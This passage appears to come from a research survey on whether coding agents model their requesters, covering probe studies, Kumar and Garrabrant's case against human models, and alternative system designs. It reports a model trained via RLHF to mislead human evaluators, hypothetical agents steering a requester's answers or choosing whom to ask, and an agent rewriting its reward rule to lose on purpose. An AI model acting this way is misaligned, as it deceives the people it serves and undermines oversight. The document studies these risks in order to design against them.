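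A profile can also be wrong. Two computer science students checked 91 claims in Huang and colleagues' files against the developers' sessions, and each found that the sessions contradicted or did not sufficiently support 12% to 13% of them. Even a correct claim can go out of date. Dana may have refused new dependencies because of one project's security rules, and an agent that still follows the note a year later might write hundreds of lines of code to avoid a package she would happily install. Huang and colleagues therefore want developers to be able to inspect and correct their profiles, and agents to put the current request first.

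## Whether language models already represent what the requester means

Deleting a developer's profile does not remove whatever the language model learned about people in training. If the language model learned to infer what a writer wants, the agent still has an implicit model of the requester.

### Why predicting text might produce a model of the writer

A language model learns by predicting how a text continues. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argued that this rewards it for inferring the writer's goals and beliefs. People write to achieve goals, and what they write depends on what they believe, so a model that can infer both from the first half of a text will predict the second half better. This argument makes a requester model likely but doesn't guarantee one, whereas the theorems about agents discussed earlier try to.

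Andreas illustrated the argument with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of facts, a third believe another, and a third believe both, even where they conflict. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles that were not labeled by author. A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state after about five words. When Andreas started the network in the average state for the first type of author, 89% of the articles it generated contained only facts that type believes.

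He also cites an experiment with real text, in which Radford and colleagues (2017) trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews. The training data did not include the star ratings, yet one of the network's 4,096 neurons predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive. Holding that neuron at a high or low value made the network write positive or negative reviews, respectively.

The same could happen with software. Public projects contain many tickets followed by the developers' replies and fixes, and a model can predict a fix better if it has learned what people who write such tickets usually want.

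The main objection is that a model may need to learn only which words tend to follow which. In the invented encyclopedia, the two explanations can't be separated, because an author's beliefs are just a list of sentences that tend to appear together. Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, tried to separate them by changing what the characters in a scene believe while keeping the words the same. In one scene, someone asks "Can you open the window?" and the listener knows that the handle is broken. If the speaker doesn't know this, the question is probably a request, and the listener should explain that the window won't open. If the listener knows that the speaker knows too, the speaker is probably asking whether the window can still be opened.

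GPT-4o-mini often chose actions that didn't fit the characters' beliefs. Lombardi and Lenci suggest that earlier successes on such tests may have come from shallow statistical associations. But GPT-4o-mini was small even by 2024 standards, and a model can represent a character's belief and still choose an action that doesn't fit it.

The objection matters much more for the mental-state claim than for the weak claim. A model that has learned to associate a ticket's wording with the repair people want has information about what people usually mean, even if it doesn't represent anyone's beliefs.

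### Reading intent from a model's activations

A model's output doesn't reveal everything the model represents. Jia and colleagues reported that DeepSeek-V3 wrote 20 programs for one request, all based on the same misreading. Those programs can't show whether the model had also represented the right reading. To find out, researchers look at the model's *activations*, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network calculates as it processes a text.

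A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from these numbers. The usual kind calculates

p = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w gives a weight to each number in the list, b is a constant, and σ converts the total to a probability between 0 and 1. The researchers choose w and b using labelled examples, such as messages from people who do and don't want criticism, and then test the probe on new messages. The language model itself doesn't change.

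*From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) warns that a successful probe may have learned the task itself instead of detecting something the model had computed. Researchers therefore train probes on randomly shuffled labels and compare the real probe with a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words of the message but not their order. If that classifier does as well, the probe may be relying only on vocabulary.

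*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) used probes to test whether models represent what someone hopes to get by sending a message. In the main test, a person shares something they made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either recognition or criticism. Some messages state which, while others only imply it, for example by mentioning that the object is a birthday present for the sender's mother or is going into a portfolio. The two versions end in identical words, and the probe reads the activations at the end of the message, just before the model replies.

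Kwon tested six open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy, the share of messages classified correctly. Guessing would score 50%.

| What the sender wants | How the message shows it | Probe | Bag-of-words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition or criticism | States it | 100% | 46–48% |
| Recognition or criticism | Implies it | 87–95% | 65% |
| Support or a solution | Implies it | 71–86% | 57% |

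A message about a birthday present sounds warmer than one about a portfolio, so the probe might have detected emotional tone instead of intent. To test this, Kwon wrote warm and neutral messages for each intent, trained a probe on the warm ones and tested it on the neutral ones. It was 83% accurate on Qwen2.5-3B but only 63% on Llama-3.1-8B. Tone can't explain the Qwen result, though the evidence from Llama is much weaker. The probe might also have detected whether anything depends on the object's quality, which is closely related to wanting criticism but isn't the same.

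The models didn't always act on the intent the probe could detect. Kwon measured this mainly on messages that stated the intent. When the sender wanted recognition, three models replied without unwanted feedback 57% to 65% of the time, and the other three 82% to 93%. Kwon concludes that models represent intent more reliably than they act on it. The comparison slightly favors the probe, which was trained to make this distinction, while the models weren't told to avoid feedback.

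Kwon then *steered* the models by adding a multiple of a probe's weights to their activations while they wrote. This raised Qwen2.5-3B's rate of suitable replies from 65% to 98%, and none of 48 random directions had as large an effect. But it also reduced criticism when the sender had asked for it, from 77–80% of replies to 7–12% on the two smaller Qwen models. So steering may have changed the models' willingness to criticise more than it changed their representation of what the sender wanted. For support and solutions, steering with the probe's weights worked no better than steering in random directions.

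None of these were coding tasks, and Kwon wrote the messages, but they resemble a common situation in software. A developer who shares a finished script may want the agent to find its weaknesses or just install it. The results suggest that a model can pick up that difference from context without a profile of the sender.

### Reading who the user is

Before Kwon's work on intent, researchers had found that a chat model represents what kind of person it is talking to. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B, a 2023 model. The best probes were 94% to 98% accurate. They read the activations after the researchers had added words such as "I think the age of this user is", which may have prompted the model to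 infer the answer. Probes that read the user's last message without the added words were still 91% to 96% accurate.

Changing these representations changed the model's answers. When asked how to travel to Hawaii, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After Chen and colleagues shifted its activations towards a user of low socioeconomic status, it claimed there were no direct flights. For each attribute, they asked 30 questions and shifted the model towards each of two contrasting kinds of user. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the users 93% to 100% of the time.

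Language models generated the conversations by playing users with an assigned attribute, which they were instructed to make apparent, so real people's attributes would probably be harder to infer. The model also learned these attributes as stereotypes, which gives it a role-level model of the user. A coding agent that formed a similar impression of a requester's expertise would also have a role-level model, even without a stored profile.

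The paper's dashboard shows the model's estimates during a chat and lets the user change them. An implicit model of the user can therefore sometimes be inspected, but this requires access to the activations and a probe for each attribute.

### Probes on programming requests

Studies that apply probes to programming mostly look for properties of the code. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that a probe on a small Qwen model could predict whether the model's program would be correct before the model had written any of it. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) reads properties of the program from an agent's activations while the agent works. *An Empirical Study of Proactive Coding Assistants in Real-World Software Development* (2026) has a model predict what the developer wants from activity in the code editor, but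 it evaluates the model's answer, not its activations.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) is the study that most closely addresses underspecified requests. The researchers built 423 conversations in which a user describes a task one requirement at a time. The tasks are writing a small Python function, solving a school mathematics problem, or turning data into a sentence. A request counts as underspecified until the user has given every necessary requirement. The probe's task is to classify, from the model's activations, whether any requirement is still missing.

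The researchers scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen incomplete request a higher score than a randomly chosen complete one. Guessing gives 0.5. On four models, probes scored about 0.93, but a classifier that used only the user's words scored 0.91. Because later messages are more likely to complete a request, the researchers also compared requests at the same point in the conversation. Both methods then averaged about 0.8. The activations therefore contained information about whether a request was complete, but in this comparison the probes predicted it no better than the classifier did from the words alone.

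Kamiński and colleagues also used the probe to decide when the model should ask a question. Between 74% and 88% of its questions came when something was missing, compared with 54% to 58% when questions were timed at random. The final answers improved for two models, got worse for one and hardly changed for the fourth. Perfect knowledge of when to ask would have added at most eight percentage points. The researchers conclude that the models' main weakness was using the answers to their questions, which fits what Peng and colleagues found when requirements arrived in pieces in ICAE-Bench.

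The scores combine all three kinds of task, so they don't show how well the probe works on code alone. The probe also detects only that something is missing, not what the requester wants. None of these studies looked inside a coding agent for a representation of the requester's wishes, knowledge or beliefs.

### When a model doesn't use what a probe can read

Information is *decodable* if a probe can read it from the activations. The model *uses* the information if changing it changes what the model does. The information is *necessary* if the model can't do the task without it. If an agent represents that a requester is a beginner but asks everyone the same questions, the information is decodable but unused. If the agent uses the information to choose its questions but would do just as well with a fixed list, the information is used but unnecessary.

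In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) found information that was decodable but apparently unused. They gave a simple agent a workspace with three items and a one-line request, such as to send the draft addressed to Sam. The agent could act or ask a question. They tested each request with the same wording in two workspaces, one where a single item matched and one where several did. When only one item matched, four of the five models asked an unnecessary question 84% to 90% of the time, and Phi-4 did so 36% of the time.

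The researchers trained one probe to read whether the request was ambiguous and another to read whether the agent was about to ask. In the four models that asked most often, the first probe usually classified a request as clear even when the agent went on to ask about it. They then edited the activations just before the reply. If d is a direction of length 1 and t is the desired value along it, the edit is

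h′ = h + (t − h·d)d

which changes the activations only along d. Editing the direction for asking turned 72% to 100% of the unnecessary questions into actions, depending on the model.

On two models, the researchers also edited the direction that the probe read for ambiguity, and this almost never changed whether the agent asked or acted. Setting it to "clear" prevented one of 74 unnecessary questions on one model and none of 76 on the other. Setting it to "ambiguous" when the agent had been about to act produced one question in 25 attempts. With so few attempts, they could have missed a moderate effect. The models may also have stored the same information in other directions, or used it before the point of the edit.

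When Phi-4 asked unnecessary questions, by contrast, the probe was much less confident that the request was clear, so the questions seem to reflect real uncertainty about the request. According to the paper, better detection of ambiguity might help Phi-4 but would not fix the other four models.

*Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025), by contrast, found that changing a few neurons that encode ambiguity made models decline to answer ambiguous factual questions they had previously answered with confidence. Whether a model uses information about ambiguity therefore seems to vary with the model and the task.

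Steering is also limited evidence that a model uses a direction. Adding a large amount of the direction can change a reply even if the model does not normally rely on it. Removing the direction and seeing what the model can no longer do is a better test.

### An experiment that removes the representation

To test whether an agent needs to represent the requester, researchers would have to separate what it represents about the person from what it represents about the program. One of Ana's beliefs would be a better target for removal than her wants, because removing every trace of what she wants the software to do would leave the agent with nothing to build.

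Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to make her import program "skip the bad rows", and the rows that fail are orders from customers with accents in their names. She presumably wants to keep the orders if her earlier messages show that she thinks the bad rows are blank lines, but she wants to skip them if the messages show that she knows they are test orders. The right program depends on what she believes, since the file and the request are the same in both cases.

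The experiment could go like this:

1. Write many such pairs of requests, along with ordinary coding tasks that have complete specifications.
2. Train probes to read the requester's belief from the activations of an open-weight coding agent.
3. Remove the direction that a probe finds by replacing h with h − (h·d)d, then train a new probe on what remains. Repeat until no probe beats one trained on shuffled labels.
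4. Remove the same number of random directions from a second copy of the agent, to measure how much damage the editing itself does.
5. Test both copies on the complete tasks and on the ambiguous requests, with and without permission to ask questions.

The results would be easiest to interpret if they followed one of these patterns, where "worse" means worse than the copy with random directions removed.

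| Complete tasks | Ambiguous requests, no questions | Ambiguous requests, questions allowed | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Worse | Worse | The agent relies on the representation, even when it can ask |
| Same | Worse | Same | Questions can replace the representation |
| Same | Same | Same | The agent does not rely on the representation |
| Worse | Worse | Worse | The removal damaged coding skill, so the test is inconclusive |

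None of the studies above ran this experiment. Zavattari and colleagues came closest by overwriting the direction for ambiguity, but they did not try to remove every copy of the information, and their agents wrote no code. The direction also represented a property of the request rather than the requester's beliefs.

Even the first pattern would show only that one trained agent relies on the representation. The agent may have learned to use the requester's beliefs because they were available, even though another method would have worked as well. The researchers could check this by training the edited agent further while still removing the representation. If it recovered its skill with ambiguous requests, and new probes still couldn't read the requester's beliefs, it would have found another method. If it never recovered, the mental-state claim would have much stronger support, although a differently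 designed agent might still succeed without representing those beliefs.

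## Coding systems designed to model people as little as possible

A designer can arrange the work so that a coding agent has little use for representations of requesters, rather than removing those representations from a trained agent. The main argument for doing so comes from Kumar and Garrabrant, two AI safety researchers who in 2019 urged caution about powerful AI systems that model humans and called for more practical work on systems that don't.

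### The case for caution

Kumar and Garrabrant's first concern is that human models make a system's work harder to check. Suppose an AI system designs a transit network for a city, and people have to judge the design. A design that looks good to them probably is good if the system models only transport, but a system that also models what the judges look for may have found a design that only looks good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject. As the student's score rises, it becomes a worse measure of what the student knows.

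Avoiding human models does not fully solve this problem. If people keep rejecting designs and debugging the system until they like the result, they may select a design that fools them. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker because it acts only when people revise the system, not throughout the system's search.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, produced a small version of the problem in programming. Student evaluators checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a reward for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. Ten students then had ten minutes per program to judge whether it was correct. They approved the model's programs 14.3 percentage points more often after its training than before, though the programs were hardly more likely to be correct.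 The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 points.

Training rewarded the model only for test results, so it may have learned to fool the students without representing them at all. The experiment supports the worry about optimising for a stand-in for human judgement, and suggests that leaving out human models is not enough and that the checks used in training should differ from the ones people rely on afterwards.

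Kumar and Garrabrant's second concern is bugs. They write that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that a small error could cause a system that models people to exploit them. A system that has little information about people would have more trouble deceiving them, even if it had bugs.

Kumar and Garrabrant did not consider these arguments decisive and admitted several difficulties. It is hard to find uses for a system that doesn't model people, because people's preferences are the main source of information about what is useful. Even an abstract puzzle reveals something about whoever designed it. Imitating human thought may also be the best way to perform well at some tasks. The most serious difficulty for coding is that explicit specifications usually leave out things people care about. Kumar and Garrabrant could not see how to automate the step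 from a vague task to a correct specification without modelling humans.

### Shah's reply and the problem of oversight

Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, replied that avoiding human models necessarily reduces performance. Each bit of information about what people want halves the number of ways a system might behave, and the most useful systems obtain the most bits and interpret them correctly. Shah argued that such a system already understands people very well, even if only implicitly. He thought developers could feasibly accept the loss in performance only with strong global coordination, or if one developer was far ahead of the rest.

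In software, a specification can supply the bits. One that settles 30 independent yes-or-no decisions contains 30 bits about what the requester wants. But an agent that reads "offers expire after two hours" doesn't learn whether the requester checks code before installing it or is easy to flatter. Shah's argument is therefore much stronger against a system that has to fill in missing requirements itself than against one that receives them.

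He also pointed out that ruling out human models would rule out some kinds of human oversight that might make systems much safer. A system learns about the people who supervise how it thinks. In a conversation two years after the original argument, Shah and Garrabrant agreed that feedback on results alone can contain little information about humans, while feedback on the process probably contains much more. A coding agent trained on test results learns which programs pass, and if it is also trained on reviewers' comments about its reasoning, it learns what reviewers notice. Removing the reviewers would make a later human check more independent, but it would also remove an earlier safeguard.

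By then Garrabrant's main reason for caution had changed. He thought overseers might learn to tell whether a system was thinking about physics or about people, but he had little hope that they could tell whether its thinking about people was honest or manipulative. He therefore preferred systems that overseers could keep from thinking about people at all. Shah was more optimistic about oversight.

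### One request through four designs

Maya runs a yoga studio and asks for her booking website to be changed: "Add a waiting list for full classes." She has three preferences that her message doesn't mention: when a place opens up, members should get it before other customers, each person should have two hours to accept, and the change shouldn't add another monthly bill.

In the first design, a human analyst interviews Maya and writes a complete specification. He knows that small businesses often dislike subscriptions, so he asks about costs. His document tells the coding system to offer the place to the member who has waited longest, or to another customer if no member is waiting. It also sets the two-hour limit and rules out paid services. The coding system receives all three wishes without having to model Maya, because the analyst has done so. But his time costs money, and no document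 covers everything. If an email offer bounces, the coding system must either stop and ask him or guess what people usually want.

Complete requirements helped GPT-5.6 Luna a great deal on the Upwork jobs, but human analysts did not produce them alone. Li and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to infer the requirements that clients had only implied. Luna had less to interpret partly because Astra had already done some of the interpreting. A company that replaced its analyst with a language model would likewise shift the work of modeling the requester to another system.

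The second design replaces the analyst with a fixed form and acceptance tests. The form has fields for time limits, extra costs and a few examples with their expected results, which a programmer turns into tests. Maya enters two hours and no new costs. In her example, Ali joined the list on Monday and Bea on Tuesday, so Ali gets the place. Both are members, so a program that ignores membership passes the test. The form reflects its author's knowledge of what businesses care about, but the author didn't anticipate the membership rule and can't follow up on Maya's answers.

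A designer can check the quality of the tests without modelling Maya. For each of their coding tasks, Li and colleagues published a reference program, other programs that behave the same way, and some deliberately wrong ones. Good tests accept the correct programs and reject the wrong ones. This check would expose the gap in Maya's tests only if somebody thought to write a program that ignores membership. The results of Wen and colleagues also suggest keeping some tests hidden from the coding system, so that it can't tailor its program to all of them.

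The third design asks questions only where candidate programs behave differently, as *CONTRA* does with programs written for two plausible answers. The system would ask Maya how long an offer should last, because a two-hour limit and a one-day limit produce different results. It would ask about members only if one of the candidates gave them priority. A language model might propose that candidate because it has learned how studios treat members. A script that sorted the waiting list by each of 12 columns in the customer table, in both directions, would also produce it, but Maya would have to reject most of the other 23 orderings. The system would not ask about the monthly bill, because a free and a paid email service send the same message.

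Figures from *CONTRA* suggest how many questions such a system might ask. Averaged over four models, the questions that passed its checks on relevance, resolution and behaviour covered 50% of the key questions, but only 22% of the questions that passed matched a key question. After the language model chose which of these to ask, 45% matched, but coverage fell to 38%. The requester would therefore face between four and five questions for every useful one without this selection, and about two with it. If a designer removes the model's judgement of what is worth asking, the requester has to decide which questions matter.

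The fourth design gives the coding system a separate adviser that models the requester, as Zhou and colleagues did in ToM-SWE. The adviser's notes from an earlier job show that Maya turned down a paid mailing service, so it recommends a free one. Its notes would cover the members-first rule only if she had mentioned something similar before.

The safety of this separation depends on how strictly it limits what passes between the two components. In ToM-SWE, the coding agent adds the adviser's reply to its context. If the reply said that Maya worries about money and rarely tests new features, the coding agent could use that to get a poor program past her. A stricter design would let the adviser send only requirements, such as "no new paid services", in a fixed format that a person can inspect. Garrabrant's argument about oversight favours this design, because a coding component that receives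 only requirements has little reason to model Maya, and signs that it was doing so would be a warning.

| Design | Where a model of Maya sits | Where knowledge of people like her sits | What the design is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | The analyst's head | The analyst's head | Cases the document doesn't cover |
| Form and tests | Nowhere | The choice of fields | The members-first rule |
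| Comparing behaviour | Nowhere | The choice of candidate programs and questions | The monthly bill |
| Separate adviser | The adviser's notes | The adviser's language model | Wishes she has never expressed |

The form and the comparison of behaviour remove the individual model, while the analyst and the adviser move it out of the coding system. If the coding system is a language model, none of the four removes its population-level knowledge, because it learned about people in training. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in computer-generated virtual environments would be less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. But a system that had never learned from human text couldn't read Maya's message or the analyst's document unless somebody translated them into a formal language.

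### Whether asking a question steers the answer

Three of these designs rely on Maya's answers, which can depend on how she is asked. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code asks users clarifying questions with multiple-choice options that Claude writes. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* explains that the company built this tool to improve Claude's ability to ask questions. Options are quick to answer, but people may settle for one on the list. If an agent asks Maya whether a free place should go to the person who has waited longest or the first to reply, she may pick the longest wait and forget about her members. The agent's incomplete list would then have influenced her answer, even though the agent knew nothing about her.

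To steer Maya on purpose, an agent needs a reason to prefer one answer and some ability to predict how its question will affect her choice. Suppose it has a 90% chance of building the simpler option correctly and a 60% chance with the harder one. If Maya is equally likely to pick either, the agent succeeds 75% of the time. If listing the simpler option first and marking it "recommended" makes her pick it 70% of the time, the agent succeeds 81% of the time. An agent rewarded for success could learn to do this by trial and error. It would need to know only that people generally tend to accept recommendations, though knowing that Maya in particular defers to technical advice would make the steering more reliable.

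Armstrong, Leike and colleagues analyse this incentive mathematically in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020). In their example, a child can ask either parent for career advice and will adopt whichever career that parent recommends. Banking would bring the child a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the career by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process *riggable*, because the learner's actions change what it can expect to learn. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, and the child can't predict which, the choice of parent doesn't favour either career, and the process is *unriggable*.

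A coding agent would be in the child's position if it could ask either Ana or Ben what to do about the `copy` setting. If retiring the setting is less work, and the agent expects a maintainer like Ben to want that, it can ask him. The same knowledge of people's roles that helps the agent find the right person to ask also lets it choose the answer it gets. An agent that couldn't predict what either would say couldn't rig the result this way.

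An agent can sometimes manipulate the process even when it can't predict the answer. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally earns a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can change the rule so that it earns the reward if its side loses. It can't predict the coin, and white remains equally likely to be the side it wants to win, so the process counts as unriggable. But the agent will still change the rule, because losing on purpose is easier than winning. This suggests that a coding agent also should not control how an answer becomes a requirement.

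Armstrong and colleagues call a process *uninfluenceable* if what the agent learns depends only on facts about its environment that it can't change. A fixed form comes close, because its wording and the person who fills it in don't depend on the agent. With live questions, a designer could shuffle the options before Maya sees them, always let her write her own answer, and have someone other than the agent decide whom to ask. Shuffling would remove the advantage an option gets from being listed first, but it wouldn't restore an option the agent had left out.

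### Returning several answers at once

An agent can also show the requester several finished answers instead of asking a question. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata trained a 4-billion-parameter model to list up to five interpretations of a request, each with its own answer. For example, given the request "show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the model should return one database query that applies the budget to both genres and another that applies it only to thrillers, with a label explaining each. The requester then picks one.

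The training used questions with one or more known correct answers. For an ambiguous question, the reward was the share of the known correct answers that the model found. For a clear question, it was the share of the model's answers that were correct, which discouraged needless alternatives. The training data contained no labelled interpretations, but the model learned to write sensible ones. Human judges found that these interpretations fitted the answers they were paired with about 90% of the time.

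| Test | Correct answers found | Ambiguous questions with every correct answer found |
|---|---|---|
| Database queries (Ambrosia) | 82.4% | 74.1% |
| Database queries from a set not used in training (AmbiQT) | 66.9% | 49.1% |
| Questions about a passage (Abg-CoQA) | 78.1% | 61.0% |

A model with 235 billion parameters, prompted to do the same without the extra training, found every correct answer for only 18.3% of the ambiguous Ambrosia questions. So the training helped far more than size did on that test, though the large model came closer on AmbiQT, at 38.2%. The trained model gave too many answers to clear questions, and on Abg-CoQA only 41% of its answers to those questions were correct. Saparina and Lapata consider extra interpretations safer than silently choosing a wrong one, but users would have to read the extra interpretations.

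None of these tests involved changing a software repository. The ambiguous Ambrosia questions had at most three correct answers, and each was a short query that a computer could quickly run and compare. If each of Maya's three wishes has two options, they allow eight programs, and ten such decisions would allow 1,024. Saparina and Lapata suggest that clarifying questions may work better than a list when there are more than five interpretations. A coding agent could still use the method for one decision at a time, by showing Maya who would get the next free place under each rule.

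This approach needs no model of Maya because she picks the interpretation herself. It does depend on information about which interpretations people might plausibly intend, which the model learned from sets of answers that people had accepted as correct. The agent also writes the list she chooses from, so it could steer her by leaving an interpretation out.

### Who pays for a specification

A human analyst makes financial sense if a specification costs less than the failures it prevents. Luna's pass rate was 49% when it asked its own questions and 75% when it had complete requirements. If a failed job is worth nothing to the client, that increase is worth 26% of the job's value, or $1,040 on a $4,000 job, which might pay for a day or two of an analyst's time. The gain would probably be smaller for an agent that asks better questions than Luna, and the client also has to spend time being interviewed.

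Clients don't seem to buy complete specifications in advance, even for expensive jobs. Li and colleagues found that commissions like those in their test typically begin without critical requirements. A complete specification would be hardest to write for the design work they excluded. An analyst can record that Maya wants her website to feel welcoming, but no acceptance test can determine whether it does.

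This drawback matters more when companies compete. If one company requires a finished specification and another accepts "Add a waiting list for full classes", Maya will probably choose the second unless the first is much cheaper or more reliable. Shah's doubt about whether developers can give up performance applies here too. A form or a short list of questions would lose fewer customers than a compulsory analyst, but it would miss more of what they want.

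Some coding jobs come with most of a specification because someone has already done the work of producing it. A company that wants to translate an old program into a new programming language can use the old program's outputs as tests, though someone must decide which of its bugs to keep. A programmer who needs support for a published file format can supply the standard, and a request to make a slow function faster usually means its results should stay the same. A coding system that knows little about people could begin with jobs like these. Shah also favoured steering AI towards work such as physics and engineering, which needs less knowledge of people than sales or marketing.
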